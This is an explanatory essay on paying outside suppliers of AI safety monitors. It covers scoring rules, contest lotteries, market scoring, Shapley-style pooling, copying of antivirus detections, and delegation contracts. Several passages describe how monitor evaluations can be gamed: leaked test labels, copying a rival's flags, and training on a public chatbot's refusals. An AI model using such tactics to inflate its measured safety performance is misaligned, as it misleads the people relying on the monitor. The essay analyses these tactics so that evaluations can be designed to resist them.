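A buyer gains little from learning whether a transcript is 60% or 90% likely to be harmful if it would block the transcript either way. At the prices used earlier, $5 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a miss, it should flag anything with a probability above about 0.1%. Suppose a monitor reports 0.05% for a transcript whose true probability is 0.2%. The buyer lets the transcript through, which raises the buyer's expected cost from about $5 to $10. At $1,000 per unit of loss, this error would cost the supplier about a fifth of a cent under the Brier score and $1.27 under the log rule.

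*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Brier score and the log rule differ. Each threshold corresponds to a different ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. The Brier score in effect averages the loss from bad decisions evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so thresholds below 1% get a hundredth of the weight. The log rule gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

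A buyer that knows its threshold only roughly can restrict the average to a band from a to b. For each case, the referee moves the report to the nearest point in the band, written clip(r), and calculates

band loss = [(x − clip(r))² − (x − clip(x))²] / (b − a).

With the subtraction, a perfect forecast has a loss of zero. If the band runs from 0.05% to 0.2% and the rate matches the buyer's costs, the error above would cost the supplier about $3.75, much closer to the buyer's loss of $5.

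Flores and colleagues tested the band version on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about whether to offer preventive treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, so they adjusted one model to do well around 2%. Over all thresholds, its Brier loss was worse than the unadjusted model's (0.0415 compared with 0.0263), but between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest loss of the four models tested. A monitoring contract that used the ordinary Brier score could similarly pay the wrong supplier.

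The band version is proper but not strictly proper, since a supplier earns the same amount for reporting 0.3% as for reporting 95% when both are above the band, even though reviewers would want to distinguish the two cases. The buyer can fix this by adding a small payment based on the ordinary Brier or log score. Both scores are strictly proper, and adding a strictly proper rule to a proper one makes the total strictly proper.

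All of this assumes that the buyer can decide about each transcript separately, so it works better for a monitor that blocks automatically than for one that sends flags to reviewers with limited time.

### What a single prize does to the reports

A buyer choosing among several suppliers may prefer to hold a contest and give the whole fund to the one with the best total score. This removes much of the incentive to report honest probabilities that a proper scoring rule creates, because each supplier now tries to maximize its chance of coming first instead of its expected score.

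Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who are paid by a proper scoring rule but also want to beat a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate, moving their reports towards 0 or 1, which can make a forecaster with accurate beliefs look overconfident. A buyer can adjust for the exaggeration only if it knows how much each supplier wants to win.

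*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize by predicting one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second reports 0.9. If the first reports 0.8, it believes it has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event does not happen. Reporting 0.95 raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins if the event happens, and raises its expected Brier loss only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

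In a contest among three forecasters, the best one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her report is correct.

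Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, used this kind of reasoning to win a real contest, held in 2017 by the data-science platform Kaggle, to forecast the US college basketball tournament March Madness. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, he beat more than 440 competitors by modelling both the games and his rivals' likely entries. In an interview excerpted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he says he simulated 10,000 leaderboards and chose the pair of entries that most often finished in the top five, the places that won prizes. He estimated his chance of a prize at 25%, compared with 15% if he had submitted his best probabilities. Part of that gain may have come from having two different entries. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such tactics harm the organiser because the forecasts are less honest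 and entrants spend effort studying one another.

A longer test doesn't necessarily help. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead should hedge by moving its reports towards those of its rivals. Suppose the leader knows that one outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while everyone else reports 50%. If the leader reports 90%, it wins when more than 70% of the events go as expected. If it reports 70%, it wins when more than 60% do. With 32 events, hedging raises its chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but makes every probability it gives the buyer wrong by 20 points. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters of similar skill who are unsure of each other's reports will be roughly honest. With more than two, they expect even skilled forecasters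 to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the others.

Changing the scoring formula cannot fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one that involves no chance in picking the winner, is strictly truthful. If the rivals' reports are fixed, a supplier's report determines only the combinations of labels for which that supplier wins. A finite number of cases has finitely many combinations of labels, but there are infinitely many possible reports, so at least two reports must win for exactly the same combinations. A supplier that believes one of them could submit the other without changing its chance of winning.

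### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues therefore bring chance into the contest with a method called ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. For n suppliers and one test case, it works as follows:

1. Each supplier's monitor reports a probability of harm.
2. The referee reveals the label and gives each supplier a score of R = 1 − Brier loss, which lies between 0 and 1.
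3. The referee sets each supplier's chance of winning at 1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others).
4. The referee draws the winner at random using those chances.

The chances always add up to 1. A supplier can affect its own chance only through its own R, so it does best by reporting honestly, which maximises its expected score. The idea of subtracting the rivals' average comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Dividing each score by the total instead would bring back a reason to misreport, because the total depends on the label.

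In the contest between beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first supplier now expects to win 50.5% of the time if it is honest and 49.4% if it reports 0.95. Honesty improves its chances only slightly because ELF is poor at finding the best supplier. With several test cases, the referee averages each supplier's chances across the cases, and no supplier's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of suppliers. With ten suppliers, even a perfect one will lose at least 80% of the time.

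I-ELF, a version of ELF for independent events, is better at finding the best supplier. The referee runs a separate ELF lottery for each case, gives each winner a point, and awards the prize to the supplier with the most points. As the number of cases grows, the most accurate supplier becomes almost certain to win. The guarantee of honesty holds only if learning about one case would not change a supplier's beliefs about the others. A scoring set containing ten versions of the same attack breaks that condition, and *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that the guarantee then fails.

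I-ELF also needs many labelled cases. Suppose a buyer is choosing among five suppliers and wants 95% confidence that the winner's accuracy (1 minus the average squared distance from the true probabilities) is within 0.05 of the best. By the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues, about 46,000 cases would be enough. An ordinary contest would need fewer than 4,000 if all the suppliers reported honestly. Both figures assume a set with many harmful cases. On the running example's set, a monitor that always reported zero would be within 0.004 of a perfect one, well inside the 0.05 margin.

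Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise in which a supplier's chance of winning rises smoothly with its total score. This rule keeps reports close to the suppliers' beliefs, though not exactly honest, and the number of cases it needs grows much more slowly with the number of suppliers. For a buyer that chooses a supplier every month, *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to repeated rounds and keeps reports exactly honest under the same independence condition.

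The supplier with the best monitor can still lose the lottery, and few companies would want to explain that to their investors. A buyer that can afford to pay several suppliers should probably pay each according to its own score, or use a market scoring rule, which pays each supplier for improving on the previous report. The lotteries make more sense when the buyer can hire only one supplier.

### Honest reports of leaked answers

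Under a proper scoring rule, a supplier maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probabilities it believes, even if it bases them on information it shouldn't have. A supplier that has obtained the labels can honestly report a probability of 1 for every harmful transcript and 0 for every harmless one, and collect the full payment.

The proof for the Brier score also shows how much a supplier gains from a leaked answer. A supplier that believes the probability is p has an expected loss of at least p(1 − p), whatever it reports, unless it learns the label. Learning the label reduces its expected loss by 0.16 at p = 0.8 and by 0.25, the maximum, at p = 0.5. Leaked answers are therefore most valuable for the cases that are hardest for the monitor, where the buyer also most needs an honest test. The payments may themselves leak the answers, since a supplier can sometimes work out the labels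 from its log scores.

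## Paying for what each supplier adds to a pool

A buyer can run several monitors on the same traffic and send reviewers anything that at least one of them flags. But if it pays each supplier for its own catches, it will pay more than once for any case that more than one supplier catches. Suppose supplier A catches 320 of the 400 harmful cases in the scoring set and supplier B catches 280, including 240 that A also catches. At $250 per catch, the buyer would owe them $150,000. Together they catch only 360 different cases, worth $90,000 at that price. The buyer can avoid the overpayment by paying each supplier only for what it adds to the others' catches.

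### Improving a shared forecast

The economist Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a way to do this with probabilities. The buyer posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Whoever does so receives the new forecast's score under a proper scoring rule and pays the score of the forecast it replaced:

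payment = score of new forecast − score of old forecast.

A supplier that disagrees with the current forecast expects to profit by changing the forecast to what it believes, while one that agrees can leave the forecast alone and lose nothing.

If A improves the opening forecast and B then improves A's, the buyer pays

(A's score − opening score) + (B's score − A's score) = B's score − opening score.

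A's score cancels out, so the buyer's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts. Ten suppliers cost no more than one if they reach the same final forecast. With the Brier score priced at $250 per unit of loss and a first forecast of zero for every case in the scoring set, the buyer can never owe more than the $100,000 performance fund.

The buyer pays for every improvement on the opening forecast, so its choice of forecast affects the bill. Under the logarithmic rule at b dollars per unit, Chen and Vaughan give a maximum bill of b × ln N for an event whose N outcomes open at equal probability, or 0.69b for one transcript opened at 50%. A buyer that opened a million transcripts at 50% would pay mostly to learn that nearly all of them were harmless. Hanson shows that the buyer minimises its expected bill by opening at the probability it actually believes. At the running example's base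 rate of 0.01%, this cuts the expected maximum bill to about 0.001b per transcript, although a single harmful transcript could then cost 9.2b.

Hanson cites evidence that ordinary betting markets forecast well, including that the Iowa Electronic Markets beat major US opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Those markets had many traders, but a buyer with only two suppliers can still use a market scoring rule, because with one participant it works like an ordinary scoring rule.

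The argument that traders will be honest, as Chen and Vaughan present it, covers only traders who consider just the current trade. A supplier that expects a second turn could post a misleading forecast, wait for others to follow it and then profit by correcting it. Giving each supplier only one turn removes that incentive.

### From forecasts to models

Abernethy and Frongillo (2018), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, extend the idea from forecasts to whole models. Their Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism works like this:

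1. The buyer posts a starting model.
2. A supplier pays a deposit and replaces the model with a changed version, which the buyer posts for everyone to see.
3. Other suppliers make further changes in the same way.
4. The buyer closes the process and reveals the test data.
5. Each supplier gets back its deposit, plus the amount by which its change reduced the loss or minus the amount by which it increased it.

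The buyer can choose almost any measure of loss, including one that weights misses and false alarms differently. As in Hanson's market, the intermediate losses cancel when the payments are added up, so the total equals the loss of the first model minus the loss of the last. If the suppliers make the model worse overall, they pay the buyer.

The deposit protects the buyer from a supplier that makes a bad change and then can't pay for it. It therefore has to cover the largest loss the change could cause. At $250 per unit of Brier loss, a supplier that raises one report from 0 to 1 loses $250 if the case turns out to be harmless. To enter 280 catches and 100 false alarms into an empty forecast, B would have to deposit $95,000, which is a lot for a small firm. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving early participants vouchers to use in place of cash. The vouchers add to the buyer's costs, and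 a supplier betting with a voucher has little to lose from a reckless change.

The buyer also has to decide what share of an improvement's value to pay the supplier. In an example about data compression, Abernethy and Frongillo show that a buyer that pays out the full value is indifferent to how good the final model is, because the payments exactly offset the gains. A buyer that pays suppliers a fraction of any gain keeps the rest, and recovers the same fraction of any damage from them.

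In the running example, $250 per catch is a fifth of a catch's full value. At the earlier prices, a miss costs the buyer $5,000 and a false alarm costs $5. Each harmful case in the scoring set represents a quarter of a harmful transcript in a month's real traffic, and each harmless case represents ten harmless transcripts. A miss on the scoring set therefore counts as $1,250 and a false alarm as $50. At the same one-fifth rate, the buyer would deduct $10 for each false alarm.

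Suppliers may dislike the second step more than the deposit, because it forces them to show their improvements to competitors. Abernethy and Frongillo count this as an advantage, since it lets competitors build on each other's work. But a monitoring firm's model may be its most valuable asset. The firm could instead submit only its predictions for the test cases, but the next supplier would still see those predictions, and all the suppliers would have the cases.

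Abernethy and Frongillo also propose that the buyer post unlabelled data, then label a small sample and pay according to it, without saying in advance which items it will choose. Harms in the running example are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain only about one, so the buyer would have to mix in known harmful cases.

### The Netflix Prize and its private side deal

Abernethy and Frongillo present their mechanism as an alternative to the Netflix Prize. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released 100 million customer ratings and offered $1 million to the first team to predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team that achieved a 9.9% improvement would have won none of that $1 million, and a team that achieved 20% would have won no more than one that achieved 10%. The second-place team also won nothing, which gave teams a reason to hide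 their methods and discouraged newcomers from trying to catch up.

The contest ended in a tie on Netflix's hidden data. According to *Netflix awards $1M prize to improve movie picks* (2009), the team BellKor won because it submitted its final entry about ten minutes before its rival. The Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism would also have paid the rival nothing for replacing BellKor's model with an equally accurate one, but it would have paid for combining the two models into a more accurate one.

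Abernethy and Frongillo say that the losing teams' work was in effect wasted. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), a contestant's account, describes more cooperation than this suggests. Netflix also offered an annual prize of $50,000 and required the winners to publish their methods. Several other leading teams published theirs voluntarily.

The founders of one group of contestants, the Grand Prize Team, reserved a third of any winnings for themselves and promised the rest to new members in proportion to how much each improved the team's combined prediction. The team needed to reduce its error score by 0.0092, or 92 "basis points", and each point was worth about $7,000 if the team won. Sill joined by contributing a better way to combine models, which reduced the error by more than ten points.

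When suppliers are paid for what they add to a pool, a model that performs poorly by itself can still be valuable. Sill's favourite example is a model that predicted film ratings only from the day of the week. It did terribly by itself, but it improved the combination because people rate films lower on Mondays and no other model had used this pattern. Similarly, a monitor that detects only one rare kind of attack would have a low catch rate but could be well worth adding to a pool.

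Yaser Abu-Mostafa used the Netflix contest to teach machine learning at Caltech. He graded student teams by how much their models improved the class's combined prediction, because he wanted them to try unusual methods. The combined prediction beat Netflix's software by about 6%. In a later class without this rule, one student reached 6.1% with a single entry, but that class had the benefit of hindsight, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the rule helped.

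### Who goes first

When a buyer pays each supplier for what it adds to the pool, a supplier's income depends on the order in which the buyer counts the suppliers. The table uses the two suppliers from the start of this section and ignores false alarms for now.

| | Catches credited to A | Catches credited to B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 320 | 40 | $80,000 | $10,000 |
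| B first | 80 | 280 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Average of both orders | 200 | 160 | $50,000 | $40,000 |

The buyer pays $90,000 in every row, but B earns seven times as much by going first. That might be useful if the buyer wants suppliers to respond quickly to a new attack, but the extra $60,000 also gives them a reason to release a monitor before they finish testing it.

The last row shows the Shapley value, which averages a supplier's contribution over every possible order. Ten suppliers have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but for catches, dividing the $250 for each case equally among the suppliers that flagged it gives the same result. A gets full credit for the 80 cases that only it caught and half credit for the 240 that both caught, the equivalent of 200 cases.

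If A was the first supplier, it will not welcome this arrangement. When B joins, the buyer's bill rises by only $10,000, but A's income falls by $30,000. The buyer could instead pay each supplier as if it had joined last, which also makes the order of joining irrelevant. A would then earn $20,000 and B $10,000, and the buyer would pay for only 120 of the 360 catches.

Luck affects payments for additions proportionally more than payments for going first. With a new random set of 400 harmful cases, B's 40 additional catches would usually vary by about 12 either way, so its $10,000 payment could easily be $7,000 or $13,000. A's $80,000 payment would vary by only about 5%.

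### False alarms add up too

If A and B each have a false alarm rate of 0.1% and never raise the same false alarm, the pool's rate is 0.2%. In a month of real traffic, adding B would bring ten more catches and about 1,000 more false alarms. Reviewers would read 100 harmless transcripts for each additional catch, compared with 12 or 13 per catch for A alone.

With a deduction of $10 for each false alarm on the scoring set, A would earn $79,000 by going first and B would earn $9,000 by going second. Such a small deduction makes sense only if the buyer can hire more reviewers. If it can't, the referee should hold the whole pool to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and compare the pool's catches with A's alone at the same rate.

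B may then add very little. Suppose that when each monitor has to stay below 0.05%, A catches 300 cases and B adds 30. The pool catches 330, ten more than A caught alone with the full 0.1%, so B adds $2,500 of value instead of $10,000. Shapley averaging would still pay B for 145 catches, or $36,250, because B would be valuable in a pool without A. The shortcut of splitting each catch doesn't work here, because adding a monitor changes the thresholds of the others.

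A buyer can probably do better by combining the monitors' scores, as the Netflix teams did, than by adding up their flags. A transcript with moderately high scores from both monitors may deserve review more than one with a high score only from B. The buyer would need labelled cases to find the best combination, and should keep these separate from the cases that determine payment.

### Copying on VirusTotal

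A supplier that can see a competitor's flags can raise its own catch rate by copying them. The antivirus industry has long had this problem, much of it involving VirusTotal, a service that runs many companies' scanners on any file a user submits. Participating companies receive new malware samples in return.

Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether other companies were copying its detections. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, programmed its own product to flag ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten files. A German computer magazine had earlier tried the same thing with a single harmless file, and after some months more than 20 scanners flagged it.

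ESET, a competitor whose product had not flagged the files, replied in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several of the companies had flagged only one or two files, and that at least one had called them merely suspicious. Kaspersky acknowledged that some scanners may also have flagged the files independently of its own detections. Results for the ten files that Kaspersky did not flag could have shown how often this happened, but its account does not include them.

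Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar experiment without flagging anything itself. It sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that seven products flagged the files at first and half of all the products did a week later. The increase suggests that companies were copying one another, although the account is Sharov's own and involves only two files.

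Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers could not check hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they treated many as malicious because other scanners had flagged them. A product that correctly ignored a wrongly flagged file then appeared to have missed a threat. Kaspersky and ESET later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false alarms spreading between companies could seriously bias comparative tests. An AI developer would give its suppliers the same incentive to match each other's verdicts if it labelled transcripts by a vote among their monitors.

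In May 2016 VirusTotal began requiring scanning companies to add their own scanners to its public site if they wanted to receive other companies' results through its data feed, according to its *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016). New scanners also needed certification or independent reviews that followed the standards of AMTSO, an industry testing body. VirusTotal reminded companies not to copy each other's detections without checking them. A Trend Micro executive claimed that some smaller firms had built their businesses on VirusTotal's data instead of maintaining their own detection files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*.

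The change brought in companies that had stayed out. The following March, VirusTotal (2017) announced new scanners from SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. But the change mainly addressed companies that used results without contributing anything. A company that contributed a scanner could still copy other scanners' results, and the only safeguard against this was the reminder about checking.

*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021) examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from more than a decade and disputed the common industry view that antivirus products agree mainly because companies copy the leaders. Some products license the same detection engine. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, includes results from 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree.

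### What a copy earns

Suppose a third supplier, C, submits an exact copy of A's flags. The pool still catches 360 cases, and the payment rule determines how much C earns.

| Payment rule | A and B only | After C copies A |
|---|---|---|
| In order (A, B, C) | A $80,000, B $10,000 | A $80,000, B $10,000, C $0 |
| Everyone as if last | A $20,000, B $10,000 | A $0, B $10,000, C $0 |
| Shapley average | A $50,000, B $40,000 | $30,000 each |

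Paying suppliers in order of submission gives a copier nothing as long as it submits after the original supplier. If C submitted A's flags before A did, C would take the whole $80,000. Paying each supplier as if it had submitted last gives C no reason to copy, but C could still reduce A's income to zero by copying A's flags.

Shapley averaging pays C $30,000 for contributing nothing, and a third of that comes out of B's payment although nobody copied B. A could profit by setting up C itself, since the two would earn $60,000 together compared with A's $50,000 alone. A buyer can prevent this by treating related suppliers as one, but it would need to know who owns each supplier and which models it uses. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that names malware by combining antivirus results, does something similar when it counts matching answers from products with known business or licensing ties as a single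 vote.

### Sealed submissions

The referee can prevent direct copying by having all the suppliers submit their monitors or predictions at the same time and opening them together. B then can't see A's answers to the test cases before submitting its own, and nobody gains by rushing to submit first. The referee can pay each supplier its Shapley average or what it would add if it came last, because neither method needs an order of arrival.

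Sealing submissions also removes the main benefit of the Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism, which is that suppliers can see what is still missing and work on that. Two suppliers that submit in secret may spend the month working on the same attack.

Supplier B can get around the seal by learning from supplier A's monitor before the test. If A's monitor blocks messages in a public chatbot, B can send thousands of messages, record which ones the chatbot refuses and train its own model to do the same. A buyer could check for this by repeating Kaspersky's experiment. It would ask A to block a few unusual but harmless messages, leave those out of A's score and see whether B's monitor later flags them too. The buyer should also test B on similar messages that A doesn't block, to see how often B flags harmless messages without copying A.

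Suppliers whose monitors share components, such as the same underlying language model, may miss the same cases even if sealing keeps them from seeing each other's work. Paying each supplier for what it adds to the pool at least ensures that the buyer doesn't pay full price twice for the same coverage.

### Paying for a backup

When B comes second, it earns nothing for the 240 cases that A also catches. B could switch to a cheaper monitor that catches only the 40 cases A misses and still earn $10,000. The pool would still catch 360 cases on the scoring set, but if an attacker then found a way to fool A completely, the pool would catch 40 cases instead of 280. That risk is more serious for a buyer of safety monitors than for a buyer of film recommendations.

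The buyer can estimate what the backup is worth. If A fails completely in 10% of months, B's average contribution is

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 280 = 64 catches,

or $16,000. This is the same as paying $250 for a catch that A misses and $25 for one that A also makes. Shapley averaging pays B $125 for each duplicate, which would be the right price if A failed half the time. The true failure rate is hard to know in advance, particularly when attackers are choosing their methods to defeat A, so the price of a duplicate will always involve some guesswork.

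If B also fails in 10% of months, A earns $26,000 under the same rule. A might refuse those terms because it could have earned $80,000 as the only supplier, so the buyer may have to add a fixed fee to keep both.

A market in probabilities rewards some agreement between suppliers without needing a separate price for duplicates. Suppose supplier A reports an 80% chance that a transcript is harmful, and supplier B has independent evidence that raises it to 95%. At $250 per unit of Brier loss, B earns about $9 if the transcript is harmful and loses about $66 if it isn't. The market pays B for making the buyer more certain, but not for being ready to take over when A fails.

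Duplicate catches are worth this extra money only if the two monitors are likely to fail at different times. If B runs on the same underlying model as A, an attack that fools one will probably fool the other, and the buyer should pay little or nothing for B's duplicates.

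## Fixed fees, proportional pay, thresholds and penalties

Instead of paying $250 per catch, the buyer could pay a fixed monthly fee, or pay the whole performance fund if the score reaches a set level and nothing if it doesn't.

Suppose the supplier can run either of two monitors, both at the permitted false alarm rate of 0.1%. The better one catches 80% of harmful transcripts and costs $20,000 a month to run. The cheaper one catches 75% and costs $10,000. The buyer can't see which one is running. On average, the better monitor catches 20 more of the 400 harmful cases in the scoring set. At the full value of $1,250 each, those catches are worth $25,000 to the buyer. Upgrading would create $15,000 of value for the two companies to share, but under a fixed fee the supplier earns $10,000 more by not upgrading.

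### Why a threshold can be the best contract

Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, study this problem for a client that hires a provider to train a classifier. Their model has four steps:

1. The client announces how much it will pay for each possible test score.
2. The provider decides how many training examples to buy, which the client can't observe.
3. The provider trains the classifier and hands it over.
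4. The client tests the classifier on randomly drawn cases and pays according to the score.

The provider chooses the number of examples that maximises its expected payment minus its costs. The client has a budget, which is the most it can pay for any score, and wants the most accurate classifier it can buy within that budget.

If the provider has only two levels of effort to choose from, the best contract pays the full budget for any score that is more likely under high effort than under low effort, and nothing for other scores. This becomes a simple threshold if a higher score is always stronger evidence of high effort, as it is for the two monitors here. The smallest budget that works is

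budget = extra cost of high effort / (chance of passing with high effort − chance of passing with low effort).

For the two monitors, the best threshold is 311 catches out of 400. The better monitor passes about 88% of the time and the cheaper one about 11%. Upgrading therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by about 77 percentage points, so a bonus of $10,000 / 0.77, or about $13,000, is just enough to make the upgrade worthwhile. With only 100 harmful cases, luck would matter more and the bonus would have to be about $22,000. Saig and colleagues also found in experiments that larger test sets lowered the budget the client needed.

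A buyer that uses this rule is running a statistical test of whether the supplier chose the cheaper monitor. It can make two mistakes: paying for the cheaper monitor (11%) or refusing to pay for the better one (12%). The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, identifies the test with the smallest total error, which compares how likely the result is under each explanation. Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract and the best test are the same rule, with

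total error = 1 − extra cost / budget.

In the example, both sides come to about 23%.

When the provider can choose among more than two levels of effort, a threshold is still optimal if each extra dollar of effort adds less to the chance of passing than the one before. Otherwise, the best contract may take another form. In experiments using a public database of learning curves, which show how accuracy improves with more training data, thresholds were optimal in more than 85% of cases. In the other cases, using a simple contract generally raised the required budget by less than 1%.

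The result depends on the client wanting to limit its largest payment. A client that wanted to minimise its average payment would do best to pay only for a perfect score. The better monitor would catch all 400 cases about once in 6 × 10³⁸ tests, so the payment for a perfect score would have to be about $6 × 10⁴², although the average payment would be only about $10,000.

### Setting the bar too high

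A client usually doesn't know how much accuracy a given amount of effort will produce. Saig and colleagues tested whether it could estimate this from a small pilot dataset by fitting the curve

average accuracy = a − b/nᶜ,

where n is the number of training examples, and extrapolating to larger values of n. In experiments mainly on images of handwritten digits, a client with a pilot set of about 190 examples could get the provider to train on roughly 30 times as many.

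Accuracy fell a little when the client underestimated what was achievable, but it collapsed when the client overestimated even slightly. The provider then no longer expected to pass, so it bought the smallest dataset available.

The same thing could happen to the buyer of a monitor. If it offered its whole $100,000 fund for 340 catches, the better monitor would reach that number less than 1% of the time, and upgrading would be worth about $600 to the supplier. If the referee adds a new kind of attack that is hard for every monitor to catch, a threshold that was reasonable at signing could also become too high.

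### Proportional pay with a single test case

Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, recommend a linear contract, under which pay rises in proportion to the score. Their provider also buys a hidden number of training examples, n, and its classifier has an average accuracy of

1 − θ − d/nᵖ.

Here θ is the error that no amount of data can remove, d measures the difficulty of the task, and p determines how quickly more data reduces the error. The buyer in this model maximises the value of accuracy minus the payment.

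The linear contract works even if the buyer has only one test case. A provider's average score is the same whether the buyer tests one random case or 10,000, so noise doesn't change the incentive to work for a provider that cares only about its average pay, whereas under a threshold it does. A provider that dislikes risk would still prefer the larger test.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the result with the ideal in which the buyer can observe everything and pays exactly what the work costs. Their linear contract gives the buyer at least this fraction of the ideal benefit:

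1 − 1/(p + 1)^((p+1)/p).

The fraction is 75% when p is 1, 70% when p is 1/2, and never less than 1 − 1/e (about 63%). If data is cheap enough and the unavoidable error is low enough, the buyer can set the rate without knowing either exactly. The provider then receives 25% of the value of the accuracy when p is 1, and 30% when p is 1/2.

The guarantee can hold even when the supplier slacks a good deal. At $250 per catch, the supplier in the running example would receive only $5,000 more if it upgraded, so it would run the cheaper monitor. The buyer would get 300 catches worth $375,000 and pay $75,000, for a net benefit of $300,000. Ideally, the buyer would get 320 catches for $20,000, a net benefit of $380,000. The buyer therefore gets 79% of the ideal, well above the guaranteed 63%.

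*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) examines this kind of choice. The supplier in the paper secretly chooses both a language model and how much text the model may generate while working on a task. As its share of the value rises, the supplier first spends more on the cheap model and then, at a certain share, switches to the expensive one. In the running example, the supplier switches at $500 per catch, where 20 extra catches cover the extra $10,000. Raising the price from $250 to $490 would cost the buyer another $72,000 a month without getting the supplier to switch.

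They also find a simple formula for the buyer's best offer to a supplier with only one model. The offer is √τ, where τ is the smallest share at which the supplier will do any work, so a supplier that starts work at 4% should get 20%. If the supplier has two models, the buyer has to compare that offer with the share needed to make the supplier switch models. Some models must generate a lot of text before their answers are any good, and this fixed cost raises τ. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their economic model to six pairs of openly available language models on two sets of test questions. Simple learning programs playing the buyer and the supplier settled on contracts close to the predicted ones.

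### Payment over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also study a buyer that uses linear contracts for T rounds with a provider that must learn what the buyer needs. They measure regret, the buyer's total shortfall compared with using the best available classifier in every round for free. Regret grows as T^(3/4) with a provider, and as at most T^(2/3) if the buyer does the learning itself. Leaving out constant factors, regret over 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 with a provider and at most about 460 without one.

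This result is of limited use for a safety monitor. To achieve it over 10,000 rounds, the buyer pays for about the first 1,000, then stops paying and keeps using classifiers it has already received. This works in the model because the task never changes, but a buyer facing new attacks would have an outdated monitor and a supplier with no reason to update it.

### Why the two papers give different advice

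The ideal contract in *Delegating Data Collection* is a threshold contract, in which the buyer pays the exact cost of the work if accuracy reaches a target. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this contract is also close to optimal in practice once the test set is moderately large. They use linear pay for buyers that have few test cases or don't know what accuracy is achievable.

Saig and colleagues assume that the buyer knows how likely each score is at each level of supplier effort, and that it gains nothing from unspent budget. Their advice suits a buyer that has run both monitors on its own cases and knows roughly what they cost. A buyer that is unsure what a good monitor can achieve, or expects the attacks to change during the contract, is safer with proportional pay, provided the rate is high enough to make the supplier upgrade.

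### What leaked answers are worth

The table shows average monthly pay from the $100,000 fund under each rule, with the threshold set at 312 catches.

| True catch rate | All or nothing at 312 catches | $250 per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost nothing | $70,000 |
| 75% | $9,100 | $75,000 |
| 80% | $85,600 | $80,000 |
| 85% | almost $100,000 | $85,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 |

The better monitor passes about 86% of the time and the cheaper one about 9%, so upgrading from 75% to 80% is worth about $76,000 under threshold pay and $5,000 under linear pay. Upgrading from 85% to 90% is worth almost nothing under threshold pay and another $5,000 under linear pay.

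Both delegation models assume that the supplier has never seen the test cases. Suppose instead that the supplier of the 75% monitor learns the answers to 12 cases that its monitor would have missed. The monitor's average score rises from 300 to 312, and its chance of passing rises from 9% to a little over 50%. This raises the supplier's expected pay by about $43,000 under the threshold and $3,000 under linear pay. Twelve answers chosen at random would raise it by only about $7,000 and $750, respectively, because the monitor would have caught about nine of those cases anyway.

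The threshold looks far more vulnerable to cheating mainly because it puts much more money at stake. Under either rule, the 12 leaked answers are worth nearly 60% as much as the honest upgrade. If the buyer cut the threshold bonus to $13,000 and raised linear pay to $500 per catch, so that each rule just covered the cost of upgrading, the answers would be worth about $6,000 under both. Offering $100,000 to motivate $10,000 of work mostly increases the reward for cheating.

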